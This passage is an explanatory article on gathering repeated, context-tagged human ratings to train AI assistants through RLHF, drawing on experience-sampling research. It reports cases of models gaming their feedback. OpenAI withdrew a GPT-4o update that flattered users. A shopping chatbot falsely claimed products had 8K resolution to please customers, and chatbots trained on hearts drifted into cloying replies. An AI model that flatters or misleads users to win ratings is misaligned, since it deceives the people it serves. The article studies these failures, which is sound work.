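# Repeated, context-tagged human feedback for training AI systems

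## How human feedback is collected, once or repeatedly

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on people's judgments of their answers. Someone reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the choice becomes training data. Most of these raters see each item once, in a paid session, and have no use for the answer themselves. In repeated, context-tagged feedback, the same people give short ratings over days or weeks while using an assistant for their own purposes. Each rating comes with a note of the situation, such as the task, the time pressure, the place and perhaps the person's mood. Psychologists have collected data like this since the early 1970s and call the method experience sampling. Most of their findings concern moods, pain, symptoms and habits. Few studies apply the method to AI answers, and those are recent.

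### From choices to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices to change a language model. It starts with a model that already answers questions (after its first training alone, a model only continues the text it receives) and then runs in three steps.

1. People compare answers. Each person sees a prompt, meaning the text a user gives to the model, along with two or more candidate answers, and marks the one they prefer.
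2. Engineers fit a reward model to those choices. This is usually a second language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each answer, its reward.
3. The original model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the third step for ChatGPT similarly, adding that the company combines several reward signals and that their relative weights shape how the model behaves. At this stage, human preferences reach the model only through reward signals fitted beforehand, so a detail that nobody recorded when people made their choices cannot influence the result.

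The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry formula. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. The penalty during fitting is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice, which in this example is about 0.31 if they chose A and about 1.31 if they chose B. Fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the average penalty over all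 the comparisons.

If seven of ten records for the same pair of answers favour A, the best-fitting reward difference is the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85, which gives a 0.7 probability that A is chosen. The result is the same whether ten people each chose once, seven of them firmly preferring A, or one person chose A seven times and B three times, because the formula includes the prompt and the answers but not who is choosing or when.

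### What a single session assumes

Lambert describes how AI developers typically buy human comparisons. A developer signs a contract with a data vendor and agrees with it on long written instructions. The vendor's workforce then delivers the data in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a small contract of around $500,000. AI models now produce many of the preference labels that people used to provide, but Lambert says the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

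In one-off annotation, each person rates a given item once, usually in a paid session away from real use. This assumes that the person has a preference between the answers, that they would have the same preference on another occasion, and that the session captures that preference, so that a paid annotator chooses roughly as someone who needed the answer would.

The rating form can hide cases where the first assumption fails. Some early RLHF projects used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The scale had no midpoint, so annotators who saw no difference still had to favor one answer, and engineers then reduced the rating to A or B for training. Lambert reproduces an example from his own use of ChatGPT, which asked him to choose between two answers with nearly identical content. Either choice would look the same in the data as a strong preference.

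Lambert says that human preferences drift constantly and that labelling many examples in a row may itself shift them, while the fitting procedure treats each label as independent of the previous one. In his book, he also asks but does not answer whether judgments made in a professional setting carry over to ordinary users, and whether annotators working from instructions report their own values or those in the instructions.

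A session can also miss a preference because the annotator is never shown an answer that expresses it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models answer everyday prompts and checked sets of four answers, the most that such studies usually show. On average, only 15% of the sets contained at least one answer expressing traditional values. Instructing a model to write four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Better candidate answers from the models' builders would therefore help with this problem, but asking the same annotator again later would not.

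Still, one-off data can work, because noise in individual labels tends to average out over a large dataset. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, includes a direct test in which three annotators judged each pair of answers. A reward model trained on one randomly kept label per pair improved from 66.8% to 71.0% accuracy on pairs where all three annotators had agreed, and did about as well as a model trained only on unanimous pairs. Single labels were therefore good enough for training, but they were rather poor for measuring whether it had helped, since the same model's accuracy against single labels rose only from 59.0% to 60.2%.

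Averaging, however, only removes disagreement that is noise. If people want a short answer at work and a full one at home, their choices will differ with the situation, and the average won't describe what they want in either.

### Pagers, and three ways to time a question

Suzanne Prescott developed experience sampling at the University of Chicago during doctoral work advised by Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. Participants carried pagers that typically signaled once at a random moment in every two-hour block. At each signal, they filled in a short form about what they were doing and how it felt. An early study, *The Ecology of Adolescent Activity and Experience* (Csikszentmihalyi, Larson and Prescott, 1977), gathered 753 reports from 25 adolescents over a normal week, about 30 each. The teenagers spent most of their time talking with peers or watching television.

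Phones have since replaced the pagers, and health researchers often prefer the name ecological momentary assessment. Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022), in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, count more than 1,700 publications that use the approach. They give two main reasons for it. Asking about a very short period leaves less work for memory, and asking in the middle of ordinary life lets a researcher see how an experience goes together with its surroundings. (They also warn that researchers have seldom checked how participants understand the questions, so the method's reputation for accuracy runs somewhat ahead of the evidence.)

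A study of this kind needs a rule for when to send a rating request, the notification that asks a person for a rating. Three rules are common.

Asking people at fixed times, such as nine, one and six o'clock, gives evenly spaced data, which some statistical techniques require. But people then know when the question is coming and can prepare for it or arrange to be doing something else.

Random times avoid that, and they yield a representative sample of a person's moments if the person answers most requests. But they often miss anything brief or rare. Stone and colleagues give the example of arguments with a spouse, which will seldom coincide with five signals a day over a single week. The same problem applies to using an AI assistant. Someone who consults one four times a day, for five minutes each time, uses it for 20 of roughly 960 waking minutes. If that person received five random rating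 requests a day for two weeks, on average only one or two of the 70 requests would arrive during use.

The remaining rule sends the request after an event, such as the end of a chat. This seems the natural choice for rating AI answers, and a chat program can detect the event automatically, whereas older studies often relied on participants to notice and report it. However, the data then cover only moments when the person had decided to use the assistant. A researcher who wants to know what people were doing when they chose not to use it also needs to send some requests at random times.

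### One choice, two records

In practice, the designs differ in what each row of the dataset contains. For example, a person might ask for help with an email requesting more time on a project and get a short answer (A) and a detailed one (B).

| Field | One-off record | Repeated record |
|---|---|---|
| Person | not recorded | participant 17 |
| Occasion | not recorded | day 4, second rating |
| Context tags | not recorded | at work, deadline within the hour |
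| Prompt | help with an email | help with an email |
| Answers | A and B | A and B |
| Choice | A | A |
| Delay | not recorded | two minutes after reading |

A context tag is any recorded feature of the situation in which a person gives a rating, such as the delay between the chat and the rating. The delay matters because a rating given during or just after the chat (a momentary rating) may differ from one given from memory (a retrospective rating). Both may differ from an after-use rating, which the person gives after using what the chat produced, for example by sending an email, and seeing the result.

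On day 9 the same participant asks for much the same thing from the sofa, in no hurry, and chooses B. In the one-off format, the dataset now holds two rows with the same prompt, the same answers and opposite choices. The best-fitting reward difference for that pair is zero, which predicts that either answer is equally likely to be chosen. In the repeated format, the two rows also differ in their tags, and the hurry might explain the reversal. But one reversal is just as compatible with indifference or a careless tap, and it takes many occasions, from many people, to distinguish these explanations.

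The left-hand column describes the minimum. Some recent datasets also record who made each choice, which makes them superficially similar to experience sampling.

### Panels, buttons and diaries

The largest public example is Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues released with their study of the 21 models. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A data-labelling platform hired them at $28 to $90 an hour. Annotators chose among four candidate answers to each prompt, and explained their choice in writing in 44% of the comparisons. Some prompts came from the researchers and some from the annotators, who wrote all the follow-up turns. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, compared with 6 and 19 in PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 annotators.

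Sixty-seven choices are plenty for learning something about one person's taste, and personalisation is among the uses the researchers have in mind. But the choices are spread over many different items. The overlap that Zhang and colleagues built in runs across people: at least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts, which shows how far people differ from one another on the same question. It does not show how far one person differs from themselves a week later. More ratings per head would not change that unless some of them returned to the same item, or to the same kind of item in another situation. (HH, an older dataset from Anthropic, makes the point in an extreme form. Its 115 annotators averaged nearly 1,500 comparisons each, and the data come without any breakdown by annotator.)

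Feedback buttons collect reactions from real users with real purposes, who may press a thumbs-up or a heart again tomorrow in another mood, but developers don't control when they do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot could add to messages. About 0.1% of messages received one. At that rate, a person who reads 50 messages a day would leave a heart roughly every 20 days. The hearts clustered in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to say goodbye. For training, Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as a zero, so an answer the user disliked received the same label as one the user found perfectly good but didn't think to tap.

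The reward model's average scores still tracked how often users actually gave hearts, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot. The version trained hardest on hearts received 28% more of them in a live test but scored worse on helpfulness. Pushing this training too far led to replies that ended with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!".

*CharacterFlywheel* reports similar trouble with thumbs-up data. Users tended not to press the button when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question, but to press it at the final answer or the end of the chat, where flattery is common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the type of chat rather than the quality of the reply. Meta's engineers ended up using these signals only as an additional score for ranking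 candidate answers, and did not train the chatbot directly against them.

OpenAI used its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI blamed several changes made at once, and said user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. In a shorter notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. A button pressed at the end of a chat does not record long-term satisfaction, so somebody has to ask users again later.

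Users also volunteer feedback in words, by correcting the assistant or complaining. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted such remarks from real conversations and had a larger and a smaller model revise the faulty answers with and without them. The larger model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the remark and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. An AI judge scored the revisions, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on these real conversations, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Before the test, the researchers had another model sort the remarks, and it judged that only 47.9% would hold for everyone who might ask the same question. Much of the rest was personal, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then adding that it should be vegan. Discarding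 those remarks makes sense for training one general model, but they are the more useful ones for studying how preferences depend on the person and the situation.

In experience sampling, the researcher chooses when to ask for feedback instead of waiting for people to volunteer it. People ignore some of these requests too, but a missed request is recorded with its time, while an unpressed feedback button mostly leaves no record. Some companies already use a partial version of this method. ChatGPT, for example, showed Lambert the side-by-side choice unprompted during ordinary use.

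Diary studies of AI use collect reports repeatedly and close to the time of use, but they measure something other than feedback on the AI. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 users of role-play AI companions, chatbots that keep up a fixed character, for 14 days. On each of the first seven days, participants talked with a character on a platform built for the study and reported their mood by emoji at first login, after five minutes of chat, and after five minutes more. Use stopped for the second week. Participants completed a standard eight-question depression scale at the start, on day 7 and on day 14. The study collected 2,142 mood reports, the exact number scheduled, and 17,305 pairs of messages and replies.

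The researchers sorted participants into four groups, and mood rose over the day's three reports in all of them, though in the most anxious group the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. In a group of ten people with mild distress, depression scores fell during the week of use and rose again afterwards. This rebound is the study's least reliable result. Every participant used the chatbot, so there is no comparison with people who did not. The reported test statistic (Z = 1.05) would also normally give a p-value near 0.29, far from significant, but the paper reports 0.040.

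*Generative Confidants* (2026), a diary study of people who seek emotional support from chatbots, comes a little closer to having people rate the chatbot's responses. Participants report what led them to turn to an AI in this situation, how much they trusted it during this chat, and what in its responses affected that trust. These entries contain context tags, though the study does not call them that. A Bradley-Terry reward model still could not learn from the entries as they stand, because a trust score for a whole chat does not show whether one reply was better than another.

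## Rating in the moment, from memory and after use

Anyone who collects ratings from daily life has to decide how long after a chat to ask for them. With time, people forget some of what the answer was like to read, which makes their rating a poorer record of the chat. But they may also have sent the email, cooked the recipe or looked up the claim by then, which can make their rating better informed. A rating given two days later usually mixes the two effects, and a low score alone isn't enough to tell whether the person forgot something or found something out.

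For more than thirty years, psychologists have studied how forgetting affects ratings made from memory, mostly ratings of pain and mood. The evidence on what people learn by using an AI answer is much newer and comes mainly from one set of simulations, an experiment with 200 people and a field study with eight.

### How a summary departs from the moments

Recall bias is a systematic gap between what people experienced and what they later report about it. Leertouwer, Cramer and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback*, divide remembering into two steps. A person first retrieves some of the moments, and vivid moments, or ones that match their present mood, come back more easily. The person then combines the retrieved moments into one judgment, which can take the form of a weighted average:

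remembered rating = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each x is the rating at one moment, and each w is the weight that moment gets. Equal weights give the ordinary average. The peak-end rule is the hypothesis that people weight the most intense moment and the last moment equally and ignore the rest.

Suppose someone's annoyance during a chat of five replies runs 1, 2, 8, 3, 2 on a ten-point scale. The average is 3.2, but the peak-end rule predicts a remembered annoyance of 5, halfway between the peak (8) and the end (2). If the chat continues for three more replies, each with an annoyance of 2, the total rises from 16 to 22 and the average falls to 2.75, but the peak-end prediction stays at 5. A person who follows the rule ignores how long the episode lasted, which psychologists call duration neglect. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations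 of Affective Episodes*, observed it in 32 people who rated pleasant and unpleasant film clips continuously while watching and then judged each clip as a whole. The length of a clip had little effect on the overall judgment.

The best-known test is *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003), which changed how the procedure ended. Earlier recordings from 154 colonoscopy patients and 133 patients having kidney stones broken up had strongly linked remembered pain to pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. In the 2003 study, a computer asked 682 outpatients to rate their pain from 0 to 10 every 60 seconds. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This slightly prolonged the procedure, but the added time hurt less than what came before. Patients did not know which group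 they were in.

Patients with the prolonged ending rated their pain in the final three minutes at 1.7 on average, compared with 2.5 in the other group. Afterwards they rated the total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9. Over the next five years or so, 53% of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the other group. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history and findings.

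Peak pain averaged about 8 in both groups, so the peak-end rule predicts a gap of roughly 0.45 between their summaries. The actual gap was 0.5. The comparison is rough because patients used two different scales, but it seems to favor the rule over average pain, which differed by only 0.2. Across individual patients, however, remembered discomfort correlated most strongly with average pain (0.56), then with peak pain (0.44) and final pain (0.33). Pain in the first three minutes correlated with it about as strongly (0.32) as pain in the last three. Patients remembered less discomfort after a milder ending, but their memories clearly reflected more than two moments.

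*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, found similar results. Peak-end scores had a large correlation with later summaries (0.58), about the same as the plain average did. Duration had essentially no effect.

### Ordinary days and ordinary chats

Most of the strong evidence for the rule comes from episodes that are intense, unpleasant and clearly bounded. Li, Yi and colleagues collect results from milder episodes in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026). People who judged meals showed duration neglect, but peaks and endings barely mattered. For holidays of 2 to 16 days, average daily happiness was the best predictor of recalled happiness. The influence of peaks and endings also weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event, when people rely more on what they generally know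 about such events.

The largest exception comes from a study of whole days. About 2,400 people in the United States, France and Denmark divided the previous day into episodes and reported how they had felt in each (the day reconstruction method). According to Li and colleagues' summary, the average feeling, weighted by the length of each episode, best predicted how people judged the day overall, and endings mattered very little. Both the episode ratings and the overall judgment came from memory, so the study can't show how either compares with ratings made at the time. But a chat about a spreadsheet is more like an ordinary day than a medical procedure such as a colonoscopy, so its last reply may not dominate the user's memory of it.

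People also differ in how they summarise their experiences. Leertouwer, Schuurman and Vermunt (2022), in *Are Retrospective Assessments Means of People’s Experiences?*, reanalysed data from 92 students who had reported their positive and negative emotions three times a day for 14 days and then filled in a questionnaire about the whole period. On a five-point scale, the students' summaries of positive emotions were on average only 0.06 points above the mean of their momentary reports, but the differences had a standard deviation of 0.84 because many students remembered more positive emotion than they had reported and many remembered less. For negative emotions, the summaries were on average 0.42 points higher than the momentary reports, with a standard deviation of 0.56.

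Leertouwer and colleagues then tested each student separately. For 46 students on positive emotions and 56 on negative ones, the data did not rule out that the summary was the mean of the momentary reports. This is limited evidence of averaging, because each test used at most 42 reports, and the final questionnaire listed twenty specific feelings while the momentary reports used two general questions. Still, a developer could not correct retrospective ratings by subtracting the same amount from everyone's scores, because that amount would be wrong for most people and would move some people's scores in the wrong direction.

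Momentary ratings also have problems. Stone and colleagues phoned people at random times, asked them to rate the moment before the call, and then asked which period they had been thinking of. With minimal training, 68% said they had thought of that moment, and with more extensive training, 98% did. The same review describes a laboratory study in which groups given different strengths of painful pressure gave similar average ratings, because people judged each stimulus against the others they had felt. If users rate AI answers that way, someone whose assistant slowly gets worse might keep giving it the same rating.

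### What people say they want

A developer could avoid the timing problem by asking people once, in general terms, what they want from an assistant. Two studies from 2026 compare answers of this kind with people's choices.

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) wrote 16 imaginary work emails that varied in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance and whether the email was routine. Fifty people each saw 15 pairs and picked the email they would rather have an AI help them answer. Effort correlated at 0.60 with how strongly people preferred help, while urgency correlated at about zero. Yet participants ranked urgency first when they ranked the four factors afterwards.

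The researchers overstate this by calling it an inversion. The average rank was 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, so participants ranked the two almost equally. A second comparison is weaker evidence for an effect of memory than it seems. Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave on the spot and in 66% of their reflections at the end, but the reflections covered 2.8 themes on average, compared with about one for the on-the-spot reasons. As a share of all the themes participants mentioned, urgency rose only from about 20% to 24%.

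Weights based on participants' rankings predicted 57.7% of their choices, while weights based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%. Equal weights for all four factors predicted 58.9%, so using the rankings was, if anything, slightly worse than not asking people at all. Nobody in this study rated an AI answer or had a real email waiting, so it provides evidence about when to offer help and only indirectly about how to judge that help.

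In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings of real answers from 1,396 participants in PRISM. Before any chat, the participants had said how much seven qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety, mattered to them. They then rated up to four answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. Of the twelve text features the researchers measured, length had the strongest link to the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher. Refusals and disclaimers went with ratings about two points lower per standard deviation.

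Participants' stated priorities hardly predicted which of these features they rewarded. For example, people who valued factuality did not reliably give extra points for more names and numbers, although they tended to favour models that other participants had perceived as factual. Specific requests were more informative about length, as people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their later conversations. Still, the best use of any personal information improved accuracy in predicting choices by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's shared tastes improved it by 1.11.

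Participants also rated longer answers as more factual and informative. The longer answers may have been so, but participants scored them when they read them, so the ratings measure how informative the answers seemed rather than whether they turned out to be true.

### The argument for asking at once

The case for momentary ratings as a training signal runs as follows.

1. Training should reward answers that serve the person who asked.
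2. By the time people finish reading an answer, they can tell how well it serves them.
3. Later on, forgetting and uneven weighting change that judgment.
4. A momentary rating leaves less room for both.

If all four premises are true, a developer should ask for feedback straight away. The pain and mood studies support the third premise, although the distortion varies between people and may be small for everyday chats. The fourth is reasonable if participants receive some training in what to report. The first is incomplete, since developers also care about people other than the user, but it is adequate here.

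The second premise is the weak one, though the weakness is hard to see in pain research. When a patient reports being in pain, nothing they learn later can show that it didn't hurt. But an AI's answer often matters because of what the person does with it afterwards, so they may later find that their first rating was wrong.

Suppose a tenant asks how much notice to give before leaving a flat. Answer A states confidently that one month is enough. Answer B explains that notice periods vary and tells the tenant to check the contract. The tenant is busy, prefers A and is pleased with it. But the contract requires two months, and the landlord charges for the second month.

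The momentary rating had no recall bias and recorded the tenant's reaction correctly, but it would still train a model to give the wrong answer. If 70 of 100 such tenants prefer A on reading, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward is 0.85 higher for A. If only 10 of the 100 still prefer A after moving out, the reward is 2.20 higher for B. Collecting more momentary ratings would only estimate the 0.85 more precisely.

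The second premise holds for some qualities. People know at once whether the tone grated, an answer was too long for them, or a joke was funny. The argument works for these qualities, and waiting only adds noise. It fails for correctness and for whether a plan works.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

Before releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested it with a small share of users, looking at their thumbs ratings, their side-by-side choices between answers and their usage. These users seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, though none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update, a decision it has since called wrong.

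OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear enough that the company changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

Thumbs ratings helped to train the model and were also part of the test. If users tend to reward agreement when they press the button, a model that has learned to agree will do well in both training and testing. Testing with a second sample of momentary ratings could not reveal this bias, because those ratings would have it too.

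OpenAI did not report asking the same users again later, so its account doesn't show whether after-use ratings would have caught the flattery. The expert testers were also reacting in the moment, but unlike ordinary users, they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and judged it against that standard. User feedback also helped alert the company over the weekend. A different standard, or far more users, may therefore have mattered as much as the passage of time.

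### Showing people the outcome first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give a more precise account of how immediate ratings can mislead training. They define the value of a chat to the user by what happens after it:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

At each time t after the chat, the world is in some state s and the person takes some action a, which together bring the person a benefit r that may be negative. The factor γ makes later benefits count for less. Someone who rates the chat as it ends cannot observe U, so they rate what they expect it to be. That expectation depends on their beliefs, which the chatbot has just influenced. A chatbot in training can therefore earn a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic.

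Their remedy is hindsight simulation. After the user makes a choice, a language model generates a plausible outcome, which the rater sees before giving a rating. The simulated outcome can be wrong, but the simulation leaves out what the chatbot said, so its errors don't depend on the chatbot's claims, and overselling doesn't earn a higher rating.

Liang and colleagues tested this with shopping chatbots. In each scenario the chatbot could see the true features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the result and judged pairs of chats, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The researchers separately scored each outcome, giving 0 for no purchase, −1 for a product that failed the customer's requirement, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable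 one.

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the outcome score fell below zero. In one example, it told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the models had 8K resolution, when none did. Training with simulated hindsight improved both satisfaction and outcomes. Although that training covered only shopping, the chatbot also hallucinated less on an unrelated benchmark, where its average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

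That training used no human ratings. Afterwards, 200 online participants each used one of the two chatbots and rated it. Those who had bought a product then learned whether it met the requirement, while those who had bought nothing received no new information. All participants then rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
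| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first rating, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would see no reason to prefer either. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, participants' initial satisfaction also did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

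Participants gave both ratings in one sitting, so forgetting explains little of the fall from 3.74 to 2.65. The steady scores in the other group suggest that asking twice does not by itself lower ratings. However, the scenario favored the method. The researchers told participants what to look for, no one actually bought a television, and a single fact determined whether the purchase was a mistake. The results of most advice are less clear and take longer to appear.

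### BITE: rating the same chat twice

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their own chats a second time. They built BITE, a Chrome extension that works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model sorts each chat by topic, and if the topic is one of nine, such as travel, shopping or homework, the extension sends a rating request. The participant scores the answer from 1 to 5 on qualities including relevance, trust, accuracy, clarity and harmfulness.

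BITE then waits for an email. When the participant opens one in Gmail on the same topic, the extension compares its wording with that of the chat. It divides the number of words the two texts share by the number of different words across both, and a result above 0.5 triggers the second rating request. This is a demanding test. If the chat and the email each contain 100 different words, they must share at least 67. The request shows the original prompt and answer again, which limits how much the participant has to remember, and asks whether they would now rate the chat differently. (It also asks permission to see their browsing from the time in between.)

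Eight people used BITE for two weeks. All were between 18 and 34 and used AI regularly, and five were students. The extension captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. Participants rated 71 of the conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart.

| Quality | Ratings changed | Up | Down | Average change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
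| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

A rise in harmfulness means the answer seemed more harmful the second time, so participants became more critical on all five qualities. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 conversations and fell in 32 of those 40. Where clarity changed, it fell by nearly two points on average.

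The p-values look too large for these counts. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if only chance is at work. If each conversation were a separate observation, the probability of 29 changes all going the same way would be about four in a billion, but the table gives .068. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and do not state what they counted as one observation. In its usual approximate form, this test gives .068 when exactly four observations all move in the same direction, and .083 when three move in the same direction by the same amount. The researchers therefore most likely computed one value per person, and clarity fell for four people while harmfulness rose for three.

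That would be the right procedure, since twenty conversations from one student are not twenty independent opinions. But it means the study has at most eight observations for each quality, and that two or three people could have supplied most of the 32 downward changes in trust.

The trust result is also one of five tests. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one p-value below .05. The simplest correction for this lowers the threshold to .01, and the trust result's p-value of .045 is above that.

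A larger problem is that the study had no control group. Nobody rated a chat again at a random time, or when no related email had arrived, so the study can't separate the effect of using an answer from the effect of being asked twice. A rating that started at 5 could only stay the same or fall. Participants also knew that the researchers were interested in second thoughts, and one said that the repeated questions had made them warier of the assistant's flattery. Liang and colleagues found no average drop among people who used the better chatbot, which is somewhat reassuring, but those people gave their second rating in the same sitting.

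Not every second rating in BITE is an after-use rating, either. The email suggests that the person may have acted on the answer, but doesn't establish that they did. The interviews give a better idea of what can happen between ratings. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy, relying on ChatGPT, and then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Another followed a recipe and needed YouTube to make sense of it, though this chat was not among those rated through BITE. A third raised their ratings of an answer about a school project after reading several papers on the subject.

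BITE shows that researchers can collect paired ratings from real use, and it gives some reason to expect the later ratings to be lower. It can't show how much lower they would be, or whether they are more accurate. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not measure outcomes, and they acknowledge that some of the changes may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to think after learning a result that one should have predicted it.

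### When the two ratings conflict

Suppose a person rates an answer 5 on Monday and 2 on Wednesday. A reward model that averages these ratings to 3.5 learns a rating the person never gave, so a developer may want to choose one of the two instead.

One reason to use Wednesday's rating is that the person knows more by then. They have seen the tenancy contract or been corrected by a colleague. A model trained on Monday's ratings learns to produce answers that look right to someone who hasn't checked. People also act on their later judgments. As Leertouwer and colleagues point out in the 2021 review, remembered evaluations guide decisions such as whether to continue a treatment, even when those evaluations are biased. A user who feels misled on Wednesday may stop using the assistant, even if they were pleased with it on Monday.

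Rating an answer before using it avoids several problems with after-use ratings. An after-use rating judges the result, which depends on more than the answer. A sensible restaurant recommendation can lead to a bad evening because the chef was ill. Bad luck of this kind averages out over enough ratings, but other influences don't. If people rarely stick to demanding exercise plans, after-use ratings will favour easier ones. After-use ratings also leave out people who distrusted an answer and ignored it. And they fit poorly with training on comparisons, since a person choosing between two answers usually acts on only one. Liang and colleagues could compare two outcomes because they simulated both.

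Some answers only need to help in the moment. A message that calms someone down the night before an exam has succeeded, even if it seems trite two days later.

Whether training should use the earlier or later rating depends on why the rating changed. If the person discovered that the answer was false, training should use the later rating, because the earlier one rested on a mistake. If they have forgotten why a long explanation was useful, or are in a worse mood, the earlier rating is the better guide. The two numbers can look the same in either case, so whoever requests the second rating should also ask what happened in between. The reply may still leave the reason unclear. The BITE participant who had read several papers before raising their ratings attributed the change to having had "more time to sit with it".

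## Variation within one person and how many people to ask

People also change their ratings when they have neither learned nor forgotten anything. Suppose someone gives an assistant's summary 2 out of 5. They may be a strict rater who seldom gives more, they may have been in a hurry, or their thumb may have slipped. A developer would want to treat these cases differently, because strictness will affect the person's later ratings too, hurry will affect them only when the person is hurried again, and the slip is random error.

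Psychologists separate the cases by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + trait + state + error

The overall average covers all people and occasions. The trait is how far a person's long-run average is from the overall average. The state is how far the situation moves the person from their own average, and the error is whatever remains. If the overall average is 3.5, a strict rater (−0.5) who is in a hurry (−0.6) and whose thumb slips (−0.4) gives a 2.

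This equation is the core of latent state-trait theory. According to *A theory of states and traits--revised*, one of the theory's starting points is that observations "never happen in a situational vacuum". This also applies to one-off annotation, since a paid session is a situation.

If the three parts vary independently, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the trait's share of the total:

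ICC = Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error))

With an ICC of 1, each person always gives the same rating, and ratings differ only between people. With an ICC of 0, everyone has the same long-run average, and all the differences come from situations and error.

### Which repeats separate the parts

A developer who collects one rating from each of 1,000 people can calculate how much the ratings vary but can't tell why. The same variance could come from people with stable but different tastes, people with identical tastes who were in different moods, or people answering at random. Asking another 10,000 people once each would make the variance estimate more precise, but it wouldn't distinguish between these causes.

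*RAR^2* (2026) describes the same limit for AI judges, in a training method where a judge model scores answers against written criteria. It takes at least two judgments to learn anything about how reliable the judge is. Training results improved with up to five judgments per criterion. Going from five to seven required 40% more calls to the judge and made results slightly worse in three of four settings.

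With people, it matters which repeated ratings the developer collects. Suppose each participant rates answers more than once in each of several contexts, such as at work before a deadline and at home in no hurry. The developer first subtracts the average rating for each context, in case everyone is harsher at work, and then measures how strongly pairs of ratings rise and fall together across people (their covariance).

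- Two ratings by the same person in different contexts have only the trait in common, so their covariance estimates Var(trait).
- Two ratings by the same person in the same context on different days share both the trait and the state, so their covariance estimates Var(trait) + Var(state).
- Whatever is left of the total variance is error.

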